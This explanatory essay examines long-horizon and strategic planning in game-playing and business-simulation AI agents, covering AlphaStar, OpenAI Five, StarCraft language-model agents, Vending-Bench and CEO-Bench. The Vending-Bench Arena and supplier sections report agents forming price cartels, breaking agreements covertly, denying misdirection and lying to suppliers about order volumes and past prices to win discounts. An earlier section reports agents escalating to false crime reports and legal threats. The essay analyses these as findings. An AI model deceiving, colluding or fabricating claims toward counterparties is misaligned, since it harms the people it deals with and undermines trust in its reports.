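DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II with a neural network that took in the agent's observations and actions so far in the game and gave a probability for each of the roughly 10²⁶ possible next actions. It did no search while playing, so any foresight had to come from training.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that first learned to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

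A large part of AlphaStar's strategy came from human games. The researchers needed these games because a new strategy often looks bad until the agent has learned the tactics for it. Suppose an agent fights well with ground troops. If it builds aircraft before it can use them well, it loses more often, so it learns by trial and error to avoid them before it finds out how useful they could be. In a simplified test, agents that used human data in all the ways the researchers tried reached a rating of 1,540, on a scale where a program that never acts gets 0. Agents trained without human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent.

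Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An agent that only plays against itself can go round in circles, learning to beat its latest habits and forgetting how to beat its old ones. DeepMind's answer was a league. Its main agents tried to beat everyone, while "exploiter" agents looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents met past opponents in proportion to

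(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players.

### Speed or strategy

In December 2018 an early AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing the race he specialises in. DeepMind attributed the wins to better micro and macro decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days after announcing the matches, DeepMind added that TLO's key settings inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

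Average action rates don't show what the actions were for. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recordings in five-second slices. In the second game, MaNa's peak of 615 actions a minute was higher than AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which changed nothing, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. In 15 games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and Korzekwa wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in combat in every game it won against MaNa, and it made no stray clicks. It could also see everything visible to its units at once, whereas MaNa had to move a camera around the map.

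Korzekwa concluded that speed probably decided the matches but that this was hard to prove. He had judged by eye which actions counted as combat, and he was not an expert at the game. A player commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the forum LessWrong argued instead that people can physically click as fast as AlphaStar but can't work out what to click in time. If that is right, AlphaStar's fast control was partly tactical planning, done faster than a person can.

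In a second post, in October 2019, DeepMind responded by announcing a more restricted AlphaStar, which had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the official server, where it reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 European players. TLO, by then a member of the team, said that its control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. In another of Vinyals and colleagues' simplified tests, agents got worse when the limit on actions was loosened. The researchers suggest that those agents may have refined their tactics during training at the expense of learning varied strategies.

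The ratings partly support both sides. AlphaStar's were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, depending on its race, and TLO's was about 6,334. The paper estimates the chance of winning as Φ(d/568), where d is the difference in ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, the restricted AlphaStar would have beaten TLO in 46%, 31% or 19% of games. Its strategy was clearly good enough to reach the top 0.2% of players without inhuman speed, but it no longer dominated professionals. Too much else had changed between the two versions to tell how much of the difference came from speed.

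MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. Korzekwa watched recordings of games against opponents that players believed to be AlphaStar, and saw these opponents wall themselves into their own bases and keep using tactics that weren't working. AlphaStar seems to have been better at carrying out a good plan than at abandoning a bad one. Vinyals and colleagues also caution that their anonymous games don't show how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for flaws.

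### Putting a value on distant rewards

AlphaStar's training gave the result of a game full weight, however late it came. Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, had no explicit planner, but its training discounted later rewards. In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" each defend a base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times a game.

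Under discounting, a reward that arrives n steps from now counts for γⁿ of its value, where γ is slightly less than one. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a horizon in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the length of a step. With T at 0.133 seconds and γ at 0.9993, H comes to about three minutes. A reward that far off keeps about 37% of its value. The value it keeps at other distances follows from the same formula:

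| Horizon | Reward 1 minute away | Reward 3 minutes away | Reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 72% | 37% | 4% |
| 6 minutes | 85% | 61% | 19% |
| 12 minutes | 92% | 78% | 43% |

An agent with a three-minute horizon places almost no value on an investment whose benefits arrive after ten minutes. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained at that horizon and continued its training with longer ones. It won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains tapered off.

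In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% if games that people abandoned are excluded rather than counted as wins.

People had done some of the strategic work in advance, however. They had written rules for the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, and had limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. The agent also earned rewards during the game for things like collecting resources. Such rewards work much like subgoals, because the agent gets feedback on its progress long before the game ends.

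### Strategic drift

Language-model agents usually play a version of StarCraft II with most of the tactics taken out. TextStarCraft II, an interface from 2024, describes the game in words and accepts commands such as building a base or attacking, which ordinary code carries out. Its creators also introduced Chain of Summarization, which summarizes recent events before the model decides what to do. Most of the models they tested with this method could beat the built-in opponent at level 5 of 10, according to *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025).

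Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, argue that language models playing StarCraft II suffer from "strategic drift", in which the model reacts to whatever it has just observed and, over thousands of steps, its decisions stop following a single strategy. Language models that run simulated businesses can also lose coherence.

Their remedy, EpicStar, gives the agent a memory of successful games. A rule-based program first played 20 games, and Wu and Hu stored every moment of five that it won, 4,592 in all, with the time, the situation and the action taken. During a new game, EpicStar then works as follows:

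1. It looks up stored moments from the same point on the game clock and picks the three that differ least from the current situation.
2. It takes the action from the closest match.
3. At intervals, the language model looks at recent changes and proposes actions of its own, which go into a queue.
4. When the closest match has no action to offer, EpicStar can take one from the queue.

The prompt also describes the strategy behind the retrieved moments so that the model's proposals fit that strategy. Wu and Hu call this contextual fusion.

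The opponents were all built-in programs playing the Zerg race, at levels 5 and 6, in five styles that ranged from early attacks to slow economic growth. EpicStar played 40 games at each level with each model, except GPT-4 Turbo, with which it played only 20 games, all at level 5. The last two rows give the results after Wu and Hu removed a component.

| Agent | Wins at level 5 | Wins at level 6 |
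|---|---|---|
| Chain of Summarization, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 8.3% |
| Chain of Summarization, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | not tested |
| EpicStar, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 15% |
| EpicStar, GPT-4 Turbo | 75% | not tested |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o | 65% | 27.5% |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o mini | 67.5% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini, without the model's proposals | 60% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, without contextual fusion | 65% | 12.5% |

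EpicStar also used about 75,000 tokens a game, compared with about 518,000 for Chain of Summarization.

In the row without the model's proposals, the agent mostly replays moves from a rule-based program's wins, because in the published algorithm the language model affects the game only through those proposals. It still matched the best Chain of Summarization result at level 5. At level 6, the full system won 12 games (30%), against 7 without proposals. This suggests that the proposals helped, but the difference could easily be luck. Without fusion the agent won only 5 games, fewer than with no proposals. This is consistent with the idea that proposals don't help when they don't fit the overall plan, but the numbers are again small.

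The evidence that memory itself helps is weaker than it looks in the table. Wu and Hu never ran EpicStar without its memory, because they thought it would then be much like Chain of Summarization. They copied that system's win rates from the 2024 paper, and tested EpicStar on maps from the 2024 season. When both use GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two systems are only 2.5 points apart at level 5. None of the measures tracks drift directly.

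### Whether language models are poor strategists

No humans played in these tests, but Wu and Hu's table equates levels 5 and 6 with the middle and top of the Silver league, the second lowest of seven. If the table is right, an agent that loses 70% of its games at level 6 is a weak player by human standards. This supports the claim in the paper's title, but only for the models tested, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Wu and Hu first presented the work at a workshop in 2025.

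Models from the same period performed far better with other harnesses. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, won 70% of its games at level 5 and 85% at level 6 without extra training for the game. With training, it won 85% and 95%. These figures come from 20-game tests, and another comparison in the same work gives 55% and 71% for level 6. In *Orak* (2025), a collection of video-game tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four of their matches against a built-in program, although the game paused while the models chose their actions. The low scores in Wu and Hu's table therefore probably reflect the harness as much as the models.

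Beating these programs doesn't show that a model is good at strategy either. AlphaStar's network beat the level 7 program in 96% of games after learning only by imitation, before the league training that took it to Grandmaster level.

The newest study, *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), divided the work between two models. JEV, a fast model that picks from a list of options, chose each action in about 0.4 seconds. Roughly once a minute, GPT-6 Astra set goals, spending priorities and conditions for attacking. Together they won all four games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. At level 8, where the opponent can see more of the game than a normal player, they lost in about ten minutes without ordering an attack.

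JEV alone couldn't beat level 2 in 20 minutes, and its game looks like a typical case of drift. It paid for upgrades to aircraft weapons and armour but never ordered a combat aircraft. It also never built a second base. That option appeared on its list only once it had enough money, and, following a greedy policy, it kept spending the money on cheaper things first. GPT-6's plan could reserve money for the base, and the software then hid the cheaper options until the agent had saved enough.

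The result was very different in small battles with no economy to manage. The pair won 7 and lost 98, though it destroyed 38% of enemy units on average, compared with 16.5% for JEV alone. Korzekwa also mentions simple programs that control dozens of units individually, in ways no person can, but can't win a match against a highly skilled human. So an agent can be good at strategy in StarCraft II without being good at tactics, or the reverse.

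The results of the JEV-Star battles depend on more than GPT-6's tactics. GPT-6 wrote one plan for each map, and the system reused it for all three battles on that map. JEV then chose for each unit separately, and nothing stopped several units from wasting fire on the same target. Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the software between the two versions, so they can't say how much of the gain in either setting came from the planning.

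## A simulated vending machine run for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language-model agents a simulated vending machine and measured how long they could run it at a profit. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. They wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly toward one goal over a long period, so they chose a business in which each decision is easy.

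The agent starts with $500 and one machine, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second AI agent stands in for a person at the machine, filling it, setting the prices and collecting the cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

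GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' emails, using real information about the companies. A formula simulates customer purchases. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall when the price rises. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

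In this formula, today's price doesn't affect tomorrow's demand, so an agent can set prices well with almost no lookahead. Ordering takes slightly more foresight because new stock has to arrive before the old stock runs out.

### How the early runs fell apart

Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs and scored it on net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. The last two columns give averages in simulated days.

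| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped on day | Memory full on day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
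| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

One person also did the task for five hours and finished with $844. The result is only roughly comparable with the AI runs, because the person completed 67 simulated days, while the longest AI run lasted 222. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and even Sonnet had at least one in which it sold nothing.

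The cause was usually a small mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to fill the machine. The goods did not arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have waited a few hours and checked again, but the agents looked for a larger problem and rarely got back to selling.

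Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. After failing to restock, it wrote to a support team that didn't exist and then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as a computer crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money without sending the goods. It emailed the supplier daily threats of legal action and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of calling its tools.

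In the earlier arithmetic on long plans, few of these agents' errors would count as fatal in themselves. The agents misjudged a state they couldn't see, and the mistake became fatal because they based further actions on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered once. More than 800 messages after declaring its business had failed, it found that a delivery email had arrived after it tried to restock, and it began selling again.

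Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the agents failed because their memory filled up. An agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes outside that window. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before that point.

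This correlation is fragile because it is based on only nine averages, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's is far from the rest. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that a full memory causes failure, because an agent that writes little each day both fills its memory later and gets through more days before its messages run out.

In a more informative test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, the opposite of what forgetting would produce. That evidence is also thin, because the test had only five runs of one weak model in each setting. The agents' messages are the best reason to think that memory wasn't the main problem, since they show run after run going wrong over a delivery.

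When Backlund and Petersson removed the pressure of the daily fee, GPT-4o mini's sales did not increase. The model tended to get stuck skipping from one day to the next.

### A full year with difficult suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, keeps the $500, the $2 fee and the single machine, but a run lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard averages five runs per model. The suppliers are harder to deal with. Some quote unreasonable prices, or attract the agent with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

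The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. The original score included unsold stock, and Sonnet got its highest score in a run where it kept ordering new products instead of using those in storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the starting $500 in cash. Unsold stock is now worth nothing, so a good agent has to stop reordering in time to sell what it has.

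These were the highest average balances in late September 2026:

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047.03 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,313.78 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,163.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017.59 |

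The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which gave each model six runs. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt soon afterwards, so all of these models did real business. Many of the differences between neighbouring models on the leaderboard are too small to interpret. Opus 5, for example, is only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, and its result has a margin of ±$2,094.

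Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5, for example, earned less than Opus 5. A much more expensive model may also earn only slightly more. GPT-6 Sol earns 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra, but a simulated year costs $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra. Results can vary widely within one model family. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, about one three-hundredth of Grok 4.7's balance.

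According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. In the original tests, the models became much less active after about 120 days. Staying coherent for a simulated year therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the top models, at least in a business this simple.

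Buying stock well takes a little strategic planning. Writing to many wholesalers takes time now but saves money on every later order. A backup supplier is useful only if the first one fails, and by then it may be too late to start looking. Futurism, quoting Andon Labs, reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also overpaid for stock, buying soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

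### Price agreements and broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can write to each other and trade, but each is scored only on its own balance. Each agent now has to predict what its rivals will charge and how they will respond to its prices, which is social planning.

Some agents quickly tried to avoid competing on price. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' account. Futurism adds that Opus 4.6 directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a large markup.

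In July 2026, Andon Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 against each other. Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that also draws on TechCrunch. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting it.

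Undercutting can be shrewd or short-sighted, depending on how long the truce would have lasted. Suppose 30 people a day buy one bottle each, always from the cheapest machine. While all three machines charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50 a day. A machine that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20, or $12.70 more.

If the others respond the next day and the price war wipes out everyone's profit, the undercutter loses $6.50 a day compared with keeping the truce, so after two days of war it is worse off overall. An agent with a greedy policy undercuts to get the $12.70, while one that looks further ahead keeps the truce if months remain and it expects the others to keep it too.

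The figures in this example are invented apart from the prices, and real customers wouldn't all switch machines to save a cent. An agent that breaks a truce may also have looked ahead. If it thinks a rival is about to cheat, it has a reason to cheat first, and that reason grows stronger near the end of the year, when there is little future profit left to protect.

GPT-5.6 Sol's trick was social planning because it depended on the rivals accepting the offer and raising or holding their prices. It was also tactical because the plan took about two moves and worked immediately. To call it strategic, we would need evidence that the agent had considered the price war that might follow.

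Other agents made longer plans. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale goods so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Giving up some wholesale profit now to control prices later is both strategic and social planning. However, a stated intention is weaker evidence of this planning ability than a plan that an agent carries through to a profit.

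Price agreements were common, but agents could also do well without them. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs. In four later games between GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, none of the models colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it. All three models earned less than they had when playing alone, and GPT-6 Sol's balance was 27% lower.

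It is harder to say whether refusing to collude costs money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and performed worse, both in the Arena and alone. The solo version has no rivals, so something other than restraint toward them must explain at least part of the decline.

### Suppliers that accept false claims

The agents also negotiate with suppliers, and a language model plays those too. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which tests agents on running a simulated software company, objects that such suppliers can reward "unrealistic verbal promises". A language model may grant a discount in return for large future orders because the email sounds convincing, whereas a real wholesaler can check whether the orders arrive.

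Several of Andon Labs' own examples support the objection. In one, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had also ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The false claim got Opus 4.6 a 40% price cut, according to Claude World.

Opus 5.5 used a more elaborate version of the same tactic. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts "for months", though the relationship had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price.

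These were probably not innocent mistakes, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

Andon Labs doesn't seem to have answered Chen and colleagues directly. One could reply that real buyers also bluff about competing offers and real sellers sometimes believe them, so a supplier that matches a false quote isn't absurd. Vending-Bench 2 also has suppliers that try to cheat the agent, so an agent that trusts everyone can lose money. Agents can also win without lying. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which leads the table, never lied, although GPT-6 Sol in second place did.

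These replies support the realism of individual conversations better than they support the scores. An honest agent can also benefit from a supplier that gives in too easily, and the models that write the most persuasive emails would benefit most. A direct test would be to give the suppliers fixed rules for discounts, rerun the leading models and see whether their ranking changed. Chen and colleagues use explicit rules for almost everything in their own simulation.

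### What a bank balance measures

An agent with a balance of several thousand dollars must have kept its machine stocked for much of the year, coped with late deliveries and avoided ruinous purchases. Most models in the original tests couldn't do that reliably for even three months.

It is harder to determine why an agent earns a high balance. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending businesses, points out that final outcomes alone do little to explain why an agent succeeds or fails. Some other evaluations therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

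Suppose two agents each sell 40 bottles a day at $2.50 and plan equally well, but one buys the bottles at $1.50 and the other at $1.20. Over a year, the second earns $4,380 more (40 × $0.30 × 365), which is about the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A gap of that size could therefore come from bargaining, or from suppliers that yield too easily, without any difference in foresight.

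A run of 6,000 messages doesn't imply a long planning horizon either. A program that reordered each product when a week's supply remained, and kept its prices close to the reference, could run for years without planning more than about a week ahead. Its behavior would be coherent but hardly strategic, like the long Blocksworld plans that build one tower after another. Vending-Bench 2 has difficult suppliers, and such a program would eventually fail if its only wholesaler closed. The current task therefore requires more than this, but it isn't clear how much more.

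The timing of an agent's actions would be better evidence of strategic planning than its final balance, because an agent could plan well and still finish with less money than one that planned less but bargained harder. A good strategist should search for suppliers early, when a lower price would save money for most of the year. It should also find a backup supplier before it needs one, and let its stock run down toward the end of the year.

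The scores also lack an independent check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes them, but it takes its figures from Andon Labs' leaderboard. Each model's average covers five or six runs, so one unusually good or bad run can shift it a lot.

Chen and colleagues also object that a vending machine involves few kinds of decision and a mostly stable world, so results may not carry over to a more complicated business. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors at running the vending machine, yet it was one of only three models to finish CEO-Bench above their starting balance.

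## A simulated software company run for 500 days

CEO-Bench puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company that starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The score is the cash left after 500 simulated days, and the company goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. Unlike a vending machine, which can sell its first stock within days, NovaMind has to pay for product development and advertising before anyone subscribes, so the agent must spend cash and judge whether it will earn the money back.

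Chen and colleagues at Princeton University give the agent 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, improving the product, renting server capacity, paying for customer support and negotiating with business customers. The agent writes Python programs that call the tools, and it can search 19 tables of company records, such as payments and cancellations. It can take any number of steps before moving the clock forward a week. At the start of each week, the harness erases everything from the model's context except the instructions and a file of the agent's notes.

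The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which is higher for more expensive plans. The agent can't see these numbers or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from the company's records and a simulated social media feed. These estimates go out of date because preferences drift, the economy expands and contracts, and a rival's new products make customers expect more.

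### How a saving becomes a loss

With the smaller items grouped together, the company's cash changes each day by

subscriptions + in-app advertising − servers − support − development − marketing − research.

Suppose the agent cuts spending on support. On that day only the support term changes, so the company is better off. The harm appears in the equation later. With less money, the support team resolves fewer problems a day, and outages become more likely. Each day that a problem stays open, the product seems worse to the customer who reported it. Unhappy customers also report more problems, which makes the queue longer.

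Customers pay every 30 days and decide whether to stay only when a bill is due. They cancel if no plan is good enough for its price. A customer who becomes unhappy the day after paying therefore doesn't reduce the company's revenue for about four weeks. Each cancellation also hurts the company's reputation, and more so if the customer was very unhappy. The expected number of new customers is proportional to reputation, so the same advertising budget then attracts fewer people.

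In an example with invented numbers, a company has 6,000 customers who each pay $25 a month. It cuts its support spending from $600 to $300 a day, and the share of customers who leave each month rises from 5% to 8%. The table leaves out new customers and the cost of serving existing ones.

| Months after the cut | Support costs saved so far | Subscriptions lost so far | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|---|
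| 1 | $9,000 | $4,500 | +$4,500 |
| 2 | $18,000 | $12,915 | +$5,085 |
| 3 | $27,000 | $24,718 | +$2,282 |
| 4 | $36,000 | $39,435 | −$3,435 |
| 6 | $54,000 | $75,951 | −$21,951 |

For three months the cut looks like a good decision. By the fourth, the agent may have changed its prices and the rival may have launched something, so it's hard to tell from the records why customers are leaving.

A greedy policy would make this cut on any day of the run, while an agent that looks ahead would make it only near the end, when the later losses fall after day 500 and don't count. Claude Fable 5 seems to have understood this. On day 469 of its best run, it wrote a program to lower weekly support spending from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks.

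### Three runs for each model

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Every run used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events. These are the results from July 2026:

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
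| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $70,620 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 | $64,459 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 3 | $59,625 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 of 3 | $54,327 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 3 | $38,166 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 | 401 |
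| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | $0 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 3 | $0 | 137 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 36 |
| *Rule-based program* | – | $15,756,408 | 500 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished their best runs with more money than they started with. Ranking models by their best run overstates how well inconsistent models do. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs in the same market, so its average over the three runs is about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero.

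An agent that did nothing would probably have beaten most of these models. Fable 5 was paying about $9,300 a week for server capacity with some 7,000 customers, according to the program it wrote on day 469. An idle company paying that much would still have about $335,000 after 500 days, and it could presumably rent less capacity. The agents that finished with $40,000 or $70,000 survived mostly by losing money slowly.

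The July results also differ greatly from the first ones. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the rule-based program, which had the same $15.76 million as in July. Some of Fable 5's requests in June went to Opus 4.8 instead, and one of its runs stopped because the model refused to continue.

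A change to the simulator may explain part of the drop. The revised paper contains two formulas for customers whose plan allows less usage than they want. One subtracts a penalty from the quality they perceive, and the other, in the appendix, scales that quality down, which is much harsher when the shortfall is large. If the second formula is the newer one, the revision may have stopped agents from profiting by selling subscriptions with very little usage. This is a guess, but GPT-5.5's fall from $21.3 million to $33,260 is hard to attribute to luck alone.

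The July table doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which are among the leaders on Vending-Bench 2.

Chen and colleagues also ran the simulation for only 50 days, and no model in the revised test finished above $1 million. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal. The models may also have failed to adjust to the deadline. Over 50 days, the best plan may be to spend almost nothing, but in its best full-length run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 because it was still paying for growth.

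### What the rule-based program proves

The program that beat every model in July never calls a language model. It follows a few fixed rules:

- It offers three plans, at $12, $25 and $55 a month, and never changes them.
- It picks one customer group and spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising to it.
- It spends another $200 a day on general development. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all development and advertising.
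- It spends five cents a day per customer on support, or $100 if that is more.
- It adjusts server capacity by at most one level a week, aiming to use 80% of it.

Following these rules costs about $7,000 a day before any customers pay, not counting servers. With no income, the program would reach its $100,000 floor after about 130 days. So it risks a lot of money early on one group and waits to earn it back.

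Chen and colleagues wrote both the rule-based program and the simulator, so they knew a lot that the agents didn't. The program looks up the best advertising channel for its customer group in the simulator's own table. An agent has to work this out from its sales records, and a random guess would be right only 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the rules, which combined two price lists, two choices of customer group, three levels of spending and two cash floors. They ran each version for the full 500 days and reported the best. All 24 ran on the same random seed as the language models, so Chen and colleagues chose the best version under the same conditions in which they compared it with the models.

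The program's win is therefore poor evidence that fixed rules would beat a language model in a market new to both. A fairer test would use rules chosen on other seeds and have the program learn the best channel from its own sales. Results for the other versions would also help, since the paper reports only that a $300,000 cash floor gives the same result as the winner.

Chen and colleagues designed a changing world so that agents would have to keep revising their strategy, but a program with a fixed strategy earned more than every agent that revised one. The program did no market research, served no business customers, offered no discounts and ignored the rival. The important decisions in this simulator seem to be which group to serve and how much to spend on it. People made those decisions for the program before the run began, much as OpenAI's engineers decided in advance which items the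 Dota 2 heroes would buy.

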